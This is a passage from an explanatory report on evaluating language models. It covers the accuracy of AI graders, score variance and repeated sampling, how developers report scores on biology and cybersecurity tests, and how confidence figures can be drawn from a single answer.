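$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point and 75% if it loses three. If a model follows the rule and attempts a question at the one-point penalty but declines it at the three-point penalty, its implied confidence is between 50% and 75%.

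### Who marks the free text?

Ten epochs of World-Class Biology produce 960 written answers from one model. Experts would take a long time to mark them all by hand, so evaluators often use another language model to grade free text. Multiple-choice tests may also need one. Two of Meta's models occasionally gave badly formatted answers, so Meta used a language model to extract the chosen option before scoring. Otherwise, a model could have lost marks for formatting even when its answer was correct.

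An automated grader can be wrong or give different verdicts on the same text. Lee and colleagues tested theirs for both problems. Their graders read records of models using two biological software tools, one for designing proteins and one for predicting mutations. The graders answered yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the model had checked its output. The study's main scores came from fixed rules, and the graders added detail about how the models had worked.

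To create test records with known correct verdicts for the graders, Lee and colleagues used a language model to edit records so that each clearly passed or failed one criterion. A biology expert reviewed every edited record. This produced 18 test records for each of two design tasks and 16 for each of two prediction tasks, with equal numbers of passes and fails. They then tried 14 models as graders and combined them into juries of three, which decided by majority vote. They also ran their chosen juries ten times on the same records.

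| Task | Best jury's accuracy | Chosen jury's accuracy in the ten-run test | Agreement between jurors (alpha) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Protein design, simpler | 94.4% | 88.9% | 0.55 |
| Protein design, harder | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.52 |
| Mutation prediction, simpler | 68.8% | 62.5% | 0.61 |
| Mutation prediction, harder | 75.0% | 68.8% | 0.08 |

A coin toss would score 50%, so the graders for the prediction tasks were not much better than chance. The 68.8% is 11 records out of 16, and a coin would do at least that well about one time in ten. The figures for the best juries are also somewhat flattering. Lee and colleagues had well over a hundred possible juries to choose from on each task, and the one that does best on 16 or 18 records has probably been lucky as well as accurate. In the ten-run test, accuracy was lower on all four tasks. (For the design tasks, part of the fall may come from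 a change of jury, since Lee and colleagues settled on one jury for both.)

Majority voting helps if graders make different mistakes. Three independent graders who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. In the first test, the best jury beat the best single grader on every task, but by only one record each time. In the ten-run test, the jury beat its best member on only one of the four tasks.

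Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Lee and colleagues warn against treating a high alpha as a sign of accuracy, since graders with the same blind spots will agree on wrong verdicts. The jurors hardly agreed on the harder prediction task, yet their majority verdicts were slightly more accurate there than on the simpler task, where alpha was highest.

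A grader can give consistent verdicts and still be inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.1 gave each record it judged the same verdict in all ten runs, but only 62.5% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5 Nano's verdicts varied across the ten runs for half of its records.

Grading errors pull scores towards the middle. If a grader is right with probability $a$ on good and bad answers alike, a model with a true score of $s$ will get an average score of

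$$sa + (1-s)(1-a).$$

With a grader that is right 69% of the time, true scores of 20% and 60% become about 39% and 54%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 15. Grading errors can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is 95% sure of its answers and is right 95% of the time, a grader with 90% accuracy will mark only 86% of them correct, nine points below the model's confidence.

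Graders can also penalise a model for being brief. Grok 4 got low marks on many of RAND's protein-design criteria because it wrote down very little of its reasoning. Those marks are poor evidence of how well it understood the task.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the experts

SecureBio scores all models on its public dashboard with the same standard procedure and settings, so differences between models should not come from changes in the scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score was among the highest there in early December 2026. According to SecureBio's December 2 report, the model scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio averaged the 61% score over at least ten epochs to reduce sampling noise.

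A three-point gain is small, about the same as the spread among the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. The variants shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, and their virology scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. The safeguards may have affected even the refusal-corrected scores by changing which questions the variants answered. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of the other tests, and SecureBio concluded that the results were mixed and did not show a distinct step change in biological capability.

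The lead over human specialists is much larger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6% on virology. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, this doesn't mean the model knows three times as much. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, these scores would mean that the model judged about 91% of statements correctly and the experts 74%. The model would still make only about a third as many errors.

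Some percentages in the report compare a model's results with a published baseline rather than giving the share of questions answered correctly. In one of SecureBio's multi-step tests, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the tasks in this test. The scores can exceed 100% because some of the rebuilt tools did better than the published baselines.

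Much weaker models have also reached the expert baseline on the multi-select tests. Meta's Code World Model, a fairly small model that specialises in programming, scored almost the same as the experts.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology | 22.2% | 23.8% | 52.0% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 32.7% | 56.2% |

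The virology figures are not strictly comparable, because Code World Model was tested on only the 101 questions without images. Even so, matching the expert baseline no longer distinguishes a leading model from an ordinary one.

The baseline also depends on the conditions in which the experts worked. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and they answered in the same multi-select format as the models. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and could ask colleagues, so the baseline probably underestimates what specialists can do at work. More time does not make up for a lack of training, though. Novices who had up to 90 minutes per question and the internet, but no AI, scored 5.1% on the virology test.

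The comparison favours the experts in one respect. Meta describes the molecular biology baseline as the median score of expert biologists on questions relevant to their own expertise, whereas a model has to answer questions from every specialty. The best models would presumably lead by more if each expert had to do the same.

Because of this matching, some experts answered very few questions. SecureBio reported that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who took the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests. On World-Class Biology, one specialist outscored the model but had answered only two questions, both in their own field. That is far too few to show that the specialist knows more about that field than the model does.

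## What does one answer per question tell, and what does it hide?

If an evaluator reran a test on the same model, the score would probably change a little. It would also have been different if the test's writers had chosen other questions. One formula covers both effects and shows what an evaluator gains by drawing more samples.

### The variance of a test score

Suppose a test has $n$ questions and an evaluator draws $K$ samples for each, scoring every sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability of success on question $i$. A single score on that question has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Averaging $K$ independent samples divides this variance by $K$.

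The success probabilities also differ from question to question, with variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. If the writers drew their questions at random from a large pool, the score depends partly on whether they happened to draw easy ones. The two variances add, and averaging over $n$ questions divides the sum by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{E\big(p(1-p)\big)}{K}\right].$$

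The question variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, reflects the choice of questions, and extra samples per question don't reduce it. The sampling noise, $E(p(1-p))$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions. It reflects the model's inconsistency, and taking ten samples per question cuts its contribution to a tenth.

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models does better on a particular test can treat its questions as fixed. Sampling noise is then the only source of variance in each score, and that variance is $E(p(1-p))/(nK)$. If the score is used to measure how much the model knows about the subject, the question variance matters too, because the subject includes many questions that are not on the test.

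Suppose a model scores 60% on a geography test of 300 questions, with a question variance of 0.14 and sampling noise of 0.10. With one sample per question, the variance of the score is $(0.14 + 0.10)/300 = 0.0008$. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.5 points either way.

| Samples per question | Margin for new questions | Margin on the same 300 questions |
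|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 4.2 points | 0 |

Asking each of the 300 questions ten times instead of once shrinks the margin of error for new questions by only a fifth. Writing another 300 questions and asking all 600 once would shrink it more, to 3.9 points. The reported margin for one OpenAI model on SecureBio's 322-question virology test was only 0.3 points, but the margin for new questions would probably be four or five points.

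Suppose a second model, with the same variances, scores 63% on the same 300 questions. The variances of the two scores add, so the margin on the difference is 5.1 points with one sample per question and 1.6 points with ten. The three-point lead is therefore larger than the margin only with ten samples. Even if the second model really is three points better on these questions, it would score below the first more than one time in ten when each model is run once.

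Even ten samples per question may not settle whether the second model knows more geography. That depends on how much the same questions are hard for both models. With ten samples, the margin of error on the difference for new questions is 4.5 points if the models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.5 points if the correlation is 0.9.

### Where current practice comes from

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this kind of analysis to language-model tests and has strongly influenced current practice. The statistics are much older, but developers had tended to print the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

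Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question and computing the standard error from each question's average score. How many samples are worth drawing depends on how the sampling noise compares with the question variance. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sampling noise is twice the question variance. Two samples per question here cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds.

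Ten answers to each of 300 questions should not be treated as 3,000 independent results. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows why with an extreme case, in which every rerun gives identical answers. Suppose model A beats model B on six questions and loses to it on two. Between equally good models, chance alone produces a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Ten identical runs turn the count into 60 against 20, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though the repeats add no information.

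To compare two models, Miller advises taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This paired comparison removes the part of the question variance that the models share. If both models do well on questions about rivers, a test with many such questions raises both scores without changing the difference between them.

Questions that come in groups need clustered standard errors, because answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. A model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. On one reading test, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

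Miller warns against lowering the temperature to stop the answers from varying. His example is a true-or-false test on which success probabilities are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise but triples the question variance. The margin for new questions is therefore as wide as it was with one ordinary sample, and asking each question more times can no longer narrow it. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

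A better way to remove sampling noise is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first, so it is of little use for testing the full capability of reasoning models.

Miller also shows how to work out in advance what a test can detect. On a 198-question test, going from one sample to ten lowers the smallest difference that an evaluator would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. (A slip in the covariance makes both figures slightly too high. They should be 12.9 and 6.8.)

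### How much can repetition buy?

The largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance for new questions is

$$1 + \frac{E\big(p(1-p)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

For the geography test, this ceiling is 1.71. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ceiling for real models on programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, ran each problem five times under each of two prompts, and tested every program with the site's judge.

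Excluding two models whose settings were inconsistent with the others, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's margin by at most 14%, and the most variable model's by at most 23%. The ceiling was low because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems.

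GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on 99 problems. The margin of error was about nine points either way for new problems and about two for these 99. Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent gave a margin of about four points, which is too narrow for new problems and too wide for these 99. When Zhou and colleagues used the correct intervals for new problems, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

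The figure of 1.34 may not apply to biology tests. Zhou and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.3, lower than many evaluators use, and higher temperatures usually make answers more variable. They also point out that a test with more medium-difficulty problems would have a higher ceiling.

The answer format also affects the ceiling on what repeated sampling can gain. A model that cannot solve a programming problem will almost always fail it, but a lucky guess can earn credit on a four-option question. If a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses afresh on the rest each time, the ceiling is 1.67. If the same questions require short answers and guesses never succeed, the ceiling is 1, so repetition gains nothing. All-or-nothing marking can raise or lower the ceiling, because a model that makes occasional random slips on a multi-select question will sometimes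 get the full set right, while a model with a fixed misconception never will.

Tests that rely on an AI grader have another source of noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of a 95-task test of how well a model uses software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, which wrote new marking criteria on each run. If the tasks had varied independently, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 4.7 points, and would have reached that only if every task had been equally hard. The excess is small enough to be chance, but something such as a lenient set of criteria may also have moved many results together in the same run, which the formula assumes does not happen.

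### Two models with the same score

A single-sample evaluation gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average success probability, $s$. It also gives the margin of error for new questions, because the question variance and the sampling noise always add up to $s(1-s)$. When $s$ is 60%, the total is 0.24, but one sample per question can't show how much of it comes from each source.

An erratic model might have a 60% chance of answering each of the 300 geography questions correctly, while a steady model might always answer the same 180 correctly and miss the other 120. Both would score about 60% on a single run.

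| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score on one try | 60% | 60% |
| Questions right at least once in five tries | 99% | 60% |
| Questions right on all five tries | 8% | 60% |

The 99% comes from $1 - 0.4^5$, since the erratic model misses a question five times in a row only about once in a hundred. A user who asks repeatedly could get a correct answer from it to nearly every question, but this helps only if the user can tell which answer is correct. For someone who asks once and acts on the reply, the two models are equally useful on average. But the steady model misses the same 120 questions every time, so an evaluator who knew which ones they were would know what it could not help with.

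A second sample per question is enough to tell these two models apart. Two runs of the erratic model disagree on 48% of the questions, and two runs of the steady one never disagree. In general, the expected share of questions on which two runs disagree is twice the sampling noise, $E(p(1-p))$, so half the observed share is an estimate of that noise.

Real models fall between these extremes. In the detailed-prompt runs by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 54.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53.3%, but Gemini solved 36.4% of the problems in every one of the five runs, while Claude solved 43.4%. A single run of each might have shown either model slightly ahead and could not have shown that Claude was more dependable.

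OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a dangerous-capability evaluation in which Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra ten long cybersecurity challenges. The model solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved six at least once, with an average success rate of 27%. With only one run per challenge, Sol would have solved about three on average, half the number it solved over repeated runs.

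### What developers report

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. Recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose practices are easiest to compare, show that both often draw more than one sample per question but do not always report how many.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a virology score of 58% for Mythos 5.1, against an expert baseline of 22.1%. The two are the same model with different safeguards. The caption gives the score as a mean across all trials, with a 95% interval, but omits the number of trials. For general capability benchmarks, the standard setting is an average over five trials.

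Anthropic had also updated the software that runs the virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old and 59% on the new, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. If the software caused them, more trials on either version alone would have made the scores more precise but would not have revealed the software's effect.

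The card's standard errors appear to measure different things. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Anthropic ran 10 or 15 trials per task and reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, which matches the result of pooling all 660 or 990 trials as if they were independent. On a related science test with 70 tasks and at least ten trials per task, the reported standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, about what a calculation from task averages would give.

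OpenAI states the number of attempts for several cybersecurity tests. For one, it reports the success rate for a single attempt and for the best of four, and for another it combines progress over five attempts. The card is less explicit about TroubleshootingBench, a biology test of 156 short-answer questions on which GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. That would be 75.6 questions, so the score cannot come from marking one answer to each question right or wrong. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, unless the grader gave partial credit.

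TroubleshootingBench also needs clustered standard errors, because it has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. The model scored 12 points above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. With one sample per question, the margin of error at that score would be 7.8 points if all 156 answers were independent, and 13.6 points if the three answers about each procedure were always all right or all wrong. Whether the lead is larger than the margin could therefore depend on the clustering.

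Readers of earlier reports had similar trouble. Reed and colleagues checked the report on OpenAI's o3 model against their list of reporting criteria. The report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and only 8 of the 22 that applied to another.

### Is one sample enough?

Sampling each question only once lets an evaluator ask more questions with the same number of answers. An evaluator who has a large bank of geography questions and can collect 300 answers should ask 300 questions once each. This would give a margin of 5.5 points for new questions, compared with 13.9 for asking 30 questions ten times each. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well small selections of questions reproduce the rankings from full benchmarks. For two models two points apart on a 12,000-question benchmark,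 no selection of ten questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even a random selection did so more than 90% of the time.

Common practice roughly follows this logic. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that in autumn 2025, Artificial Analysis ran a 30-problem mathematics test ten times for its index, but ran a general-knowledge test of over 12,000 questions only once.

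But questions also cost money. If adding a question costs $c_q$ and drawing a sample costs $c_s$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is to draw

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{E\big(p(1-p)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} \cdot \frac{c_q}{c_s}}$$

samples per question. At WMDP's $50 a question and 50 cents a sample, and with the variances from the geography test, the best number would be about eight. If 50 models later took the test, each model's share of the development cost would be $1 a question, and the best number would fall to about one.

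Most evaluators of dangerous capabilities cannot add questions instead of samples. Someone who runs the 96 questions of World-Class Biology before a model's release has no time to commission more. They can make the score more precise only by drawing extra samples, which does not make the 96 questions more representative of biology.

Single samples also resemble ordinary use, since many people ask once and use the answer they get. This is a good reason not to report only the best of ten tries. Averaging ten tries still fits this use, because the average estimates the same single-try success rate with less noise.

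One argument against single samples is that they make small leads unreliable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran models and reasoning methods 30 times and found so much overlap between their scores that one run of each could reverse a ranking. Another is that they hide what a persistent user could obtain. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4 to 16 samples per question and reports that these reveal higher attainable success rates than single runs suggest. Some of that rise is automatic, because a score that counts any correct try can only stay the same or rise as tries are added. The size of the rise is still informative, since the steady model would show none.

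Repeating a task is more important after a failure than after a success. One success proves that a model can do the task, but one failure is statistically compatible with a success probability as high as 95%. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to about 26%.

The uncertainty from single samples matters more when a score is close to the threshold that would change a decision. Mythos 5.1's virology score is 36 points above the expert baseline, a gap too large for sampling noise to plausibly close. But on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the same model scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, so a second run could have fallen below it.

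When a test's noise is unknown, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate the sampling noise and the question variance. On their own data, they used such a pilot on half the problems to estimate the ceiling for the other half, with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27. That error is large, since the median ceiling is only 0.34 above its minimum of 1, but the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a test on which repetition is nearly useless from one on which it could halve the variance.

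## Where can a confidence figure come from when there is only one answer?

Drawing several samples per question shows how noisy a test is and also gives a measure of confidence. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in all ten samples, it favours that answer more strongly than one it gives in four samples out of ten. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared this agreement with the confidence that small open models put into words. By one measure of discrimination, agreement among ten samples was about twice as good. But an evaluator with only one answer per question can't measure agreement and needs another source for a confidence figure.

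There are six main candidates, and they need different degrees of access to the model.

| Source of confidence | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Stated number | Text output |
| Verbal hedge | Text output |
| Abstention | Text output, under rules that let the model decline |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| Second query about the answer | Text output, or token probabilities for a finer reading |
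| Prediction before the attempt | Text output, or the model's internal activations |

### Confidence in the model's own words

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be right. The numbers tend to bunch near the top. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated figures were 90 or higher. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes similar bunching in reasoning models, where right and wrong answers get the same few confidence figures even after training aimed at calibration.

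Ghosh and colleagues also let the models pass on each question. A right answer scored one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 67%. A model that was really 90% sure would never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, and the correlation between stated confidence and the choice to answer was −0.07, close to zero. The largest of these models had seven billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

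Abstention avoids the problem of bunched numbers, but it is a coarse measure. On hazardous questions, an evaluator also has to distinguish abstentions due to uncertainty from safety refusals.

An advantage of verbal hedges is that an evaluator can collect them from answers already on file, by searching for words such as "probably" and converting them to numbers. The conversion is the weak point, because different lists assign different numbers to the same phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Unlikely" as 30–40% and "Chances are slight" as 20–30%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a list that puts them at 20% and 10%. A model could therefore look better or worse calibrated depending on the list.

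Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* that a phrase like "maybe" should be represented by a distribution of probabilities rather than a single number, because people use it for a range of probabilities and different readers understand it differently. Their distribution for "maybe" is centred on 50% and spreads out on both sides. They base the distributions on surveys of people, though, and a model may use "maybe" differently. To find out, an evaluator has to check how often the model's "maybe" answers are right.

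### Token probabilities and second queries

On a lettered multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to each letter gives its implied confidence in that answer. Confidence is harder to measure in free text because, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. A model that is certain the answer is Jupiter may still divide its probability among "Jupiter", "It's Jupiter" and "The planet Jupiter".

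An answer's probability also depends on its length. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only 35%. Researchers often adjust for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% here, but neither figure is the chance that the answer is true. A reasoning model's final answer often repeats a conclusion from its reasoning, so the answer's tokens may have probabilities near 100% even if the reasoning was weak. Some developers also restrict access to token probabilities. For this reason, Xia and colleagues could apply only five of their ten confidence methods to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

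The evaluator can avoid the problem of wording with a second query, which shows the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "True" is the confidence figure. The evaluator can run this query later on a saved answer, as long as the same model is still available.

When a model rates its own answer, the main danger is that it rates it too favourably. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models identical answers to general-knowledge questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The probability of "True" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the models instead chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. Evaluators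 can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) concludes that whether self-checking helps depends on the task, the model family and the prompt.

### Predictions before the attempt

An evaluator can also ask a model, before it answers a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. Alternatively, the evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations after the question to predict whether the answer will be correct. Running a probe takes less compute than generating a single token, but the method requires access to the model's internals and a set of training questions.

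Probes can fail badly on kinds of question they weren't trained on. Yang and colleagues trained several for the open model Qwen3-8B and measured each probe's error as the mean squared difference between its prediction and the model's success probability. On a hard factual test, a probe trained on trivia had an error of 0.06, while one trained on mathematics had an error of 0.83. Random predictions would have had an error of 0.31. An error as large as the mathematics probe's means it was predicting near-certain success on questions the model almost always got wrong.

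A probe's output may also depend more on the type of question than on the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of 11 factual settings, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. A prediction made before the attempt also cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question.

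### What reinforcement learning changed

Early research on these methods was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. The models could also judge their own answers fairly well after seeing worked examples. With further training, they could predict which trivia questions they would get right, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on other tasks.

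Most of those results came from models trained only to predict text. Developers now train models further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained this way on human preferences. It looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

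Later models do show a large loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six text-prediction models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. For Qwen3-4B, the error rose from 4 points to 24, although accuracy improved. Across the models, the error rose by an average of 16 points, of which the chat format accounted for about three. These comparisons cover all the additional training, so they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

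Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. As *RL-ARC* (2026) explains, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, on some type of question, a model's best guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess 40%. A model that gives the two guesses in those proportions earns an average of 0.52 points per question, while one that always gives its best guess earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours giving the best guess with a probability close to 100%, even though that guess is right only 60% of the time.

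*RL-ARC* adds a term for confidence based on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence but 0.04 at 20%. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) find in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewarding accuracy and calibration together pulls training in conflicting directions. Their method separates the two goals and improves calibration while keeping accuracy about the same. So reinforcement learning need not ruin calibration, but an evaluator cannot assume that a new model has the good calibration reported in 2022.

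### Learning from agreement in advance

Although agreement is unavailable for a single answer, an evaluator can study it beforehand on other questions. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, developed a method that does this without an answer key:

1. Collect a set of questions and draw two answers to each.
2. Record the first answer's confidence score, such as its average token probability, and whether the second answer agrees with the first.
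3. Fit a curve that converts each score into the rate of agreement at that score. The curve may never fall as the score rises.
4. For a new question, draw one answer, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

Many pairs of answers are informative together, even though one pair reveals little about its question. Suppose 200 answers about geography each have a score of about 0.9, and a second answer to the same question agrees with the first in 130 cases. The curve would then convert a score of 0.9 into 65% confidence.

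A more elaborate version first trains its own score on the model's internal activations, using two or five answers per question. If the activations are unavailable, it can use another model's numerical representation of the question and answer, so it also works when an evaluator can access the model only through the developer's interface.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two mathematics tasks and three question-answering tasks, in 36 combinations. They used 400 questions to fit each calibrator and 600 to test it. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

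| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, converted by the curve | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Trained score, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 answers at the time of use | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Calibrator trained with an answer key | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The method removes most of the calibration error but recovers much less of the discrimination that 100 answers would give. An evaluator could trust the method's average confidence more than its ability to pick out wrong answers.

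None of the five tasks tested hazardous knowledge, and there are several reasons to expect worse results on tests that do. The method's mathematical guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. If a model repeats the same answer every time it is asked each of 90 questions, and 60 of those answers are right, its confidence based on agreement is 100% but its accuracy is 67%. This could easily happen on a test where the model always chooses the longest option, or where it has learned a common misconception about laboratory work. Even agreement among 100 answers had a calibration error of 0.144 on question answering, against 0.037 on mathematics, and hazardous-knowledge tests are more like question answering.

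Confidence figures calibrated on harmless questions may also be less reliable on hazardous ones. When Zollo and colleagues moved the trained-score version between question-answering tasks, its error rose from about 0.12 to 0.16. When they moved the simpler version between mathematics tasks, its error was 0.14, higher than the 0.10 for unconverted token probabilities. Safety refusals could also distort the confidence figure, because two refusals would count as agreement unless the evaluator removed them.

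Zollo and colleagues' method would probably still beat raw token probabilities on many hazardous questions, but an evaluator would have to check it against known answers first. If a test has an answer key, training the calibrator on the key is better and requires only one answer from the model per question. The method is most useful for questions that nobody has answered yet, but its mistakes would also be hardest to detect there.

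### This answer or the next one

Yang and colleagues warn that a confidence figure calibrated for a model's responses may mislead an evaluator who uses it to estimate the model's success probabilities.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 50 history questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50, and it outputs "60% sure" after every answer. On average, 60 of its 100 answers will be right, so its confidence in its responses is perfectly calibrated. But as an estimate of its ability to solve each question, 60% is always off by 30 points.

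The model gets the planet question right 60% of the time. A perfect checker would give 100% to "Jupiter" and 0% to "Saturn", while a forecaster would give 60% whatever the answer.

| Source of the figure | Mean squared error for the response | Mean squared error for the success probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect checker | 0 | 0.24 |
| Constant 60% | 0.24 | 0 |

The 0.24 is $p(1-p)$, the sampling noise on this question. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, for forecasts that depend only on the question, the expected squared error against single responses equals the squared error against the success probability plus the average sampling noise. Even a perfect forecaster of success probabilities would therefore have a squared error of 0.10 on the geography test described earlier if the evaluator scored it against one answer per question.

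A novice who has an answer needs to know whether it is right. Someone assessing the danger from a persistent user also needs the probability of success, because it determines how often repeated attempts will work. Yang and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems to test the effect of confusing the two. They predicted the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. When they treated one response's correctness as the success probability, the mean squared error for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was 0.094. A probe trained on similar problems reduced the error to 0.015, although the two methods were about equally accurate at predicting a single attempt.

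Predictions made before the attempt help assess what a model can do, while second queries help assess a particular answer. A number stated after the answer could refer to the model's ability or to that answer, unless the prompt specifies which.

### When the wording changes

A useful confidence figure should stay the same when someone rephrases the prompt and change if the answer changes from right to wrong. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 models with four sets of factual questions. For each question, they compared the confidence figures across ten versions of the instructions, using only answers with the same meaning. They also drew ten answers under one prompt to see whether confidence changed with the answer's meaning.

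Most methods passed the first test and did poorly on the second. Stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points when the instructions changed. But the gap in stated confidence between two answers was only about 3 to 8 points larger when their meanings differed than when their meanings matched. This difference was 18 to 28 points for second queries and, as expected, zero for predictions based on the question alone.

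Some individual cases are more extreme than these averages. One large Mistral model answered a question about the element with the symbol Ti under ten versions of the instructions. Its answers were all equivalent, but its stated confidence was 100% five times and 0% five times. Confidence can also change sharply with the answer's meaning and still be wrong. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, a Llama model gave 100% confidence to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% to the right one, "concave".

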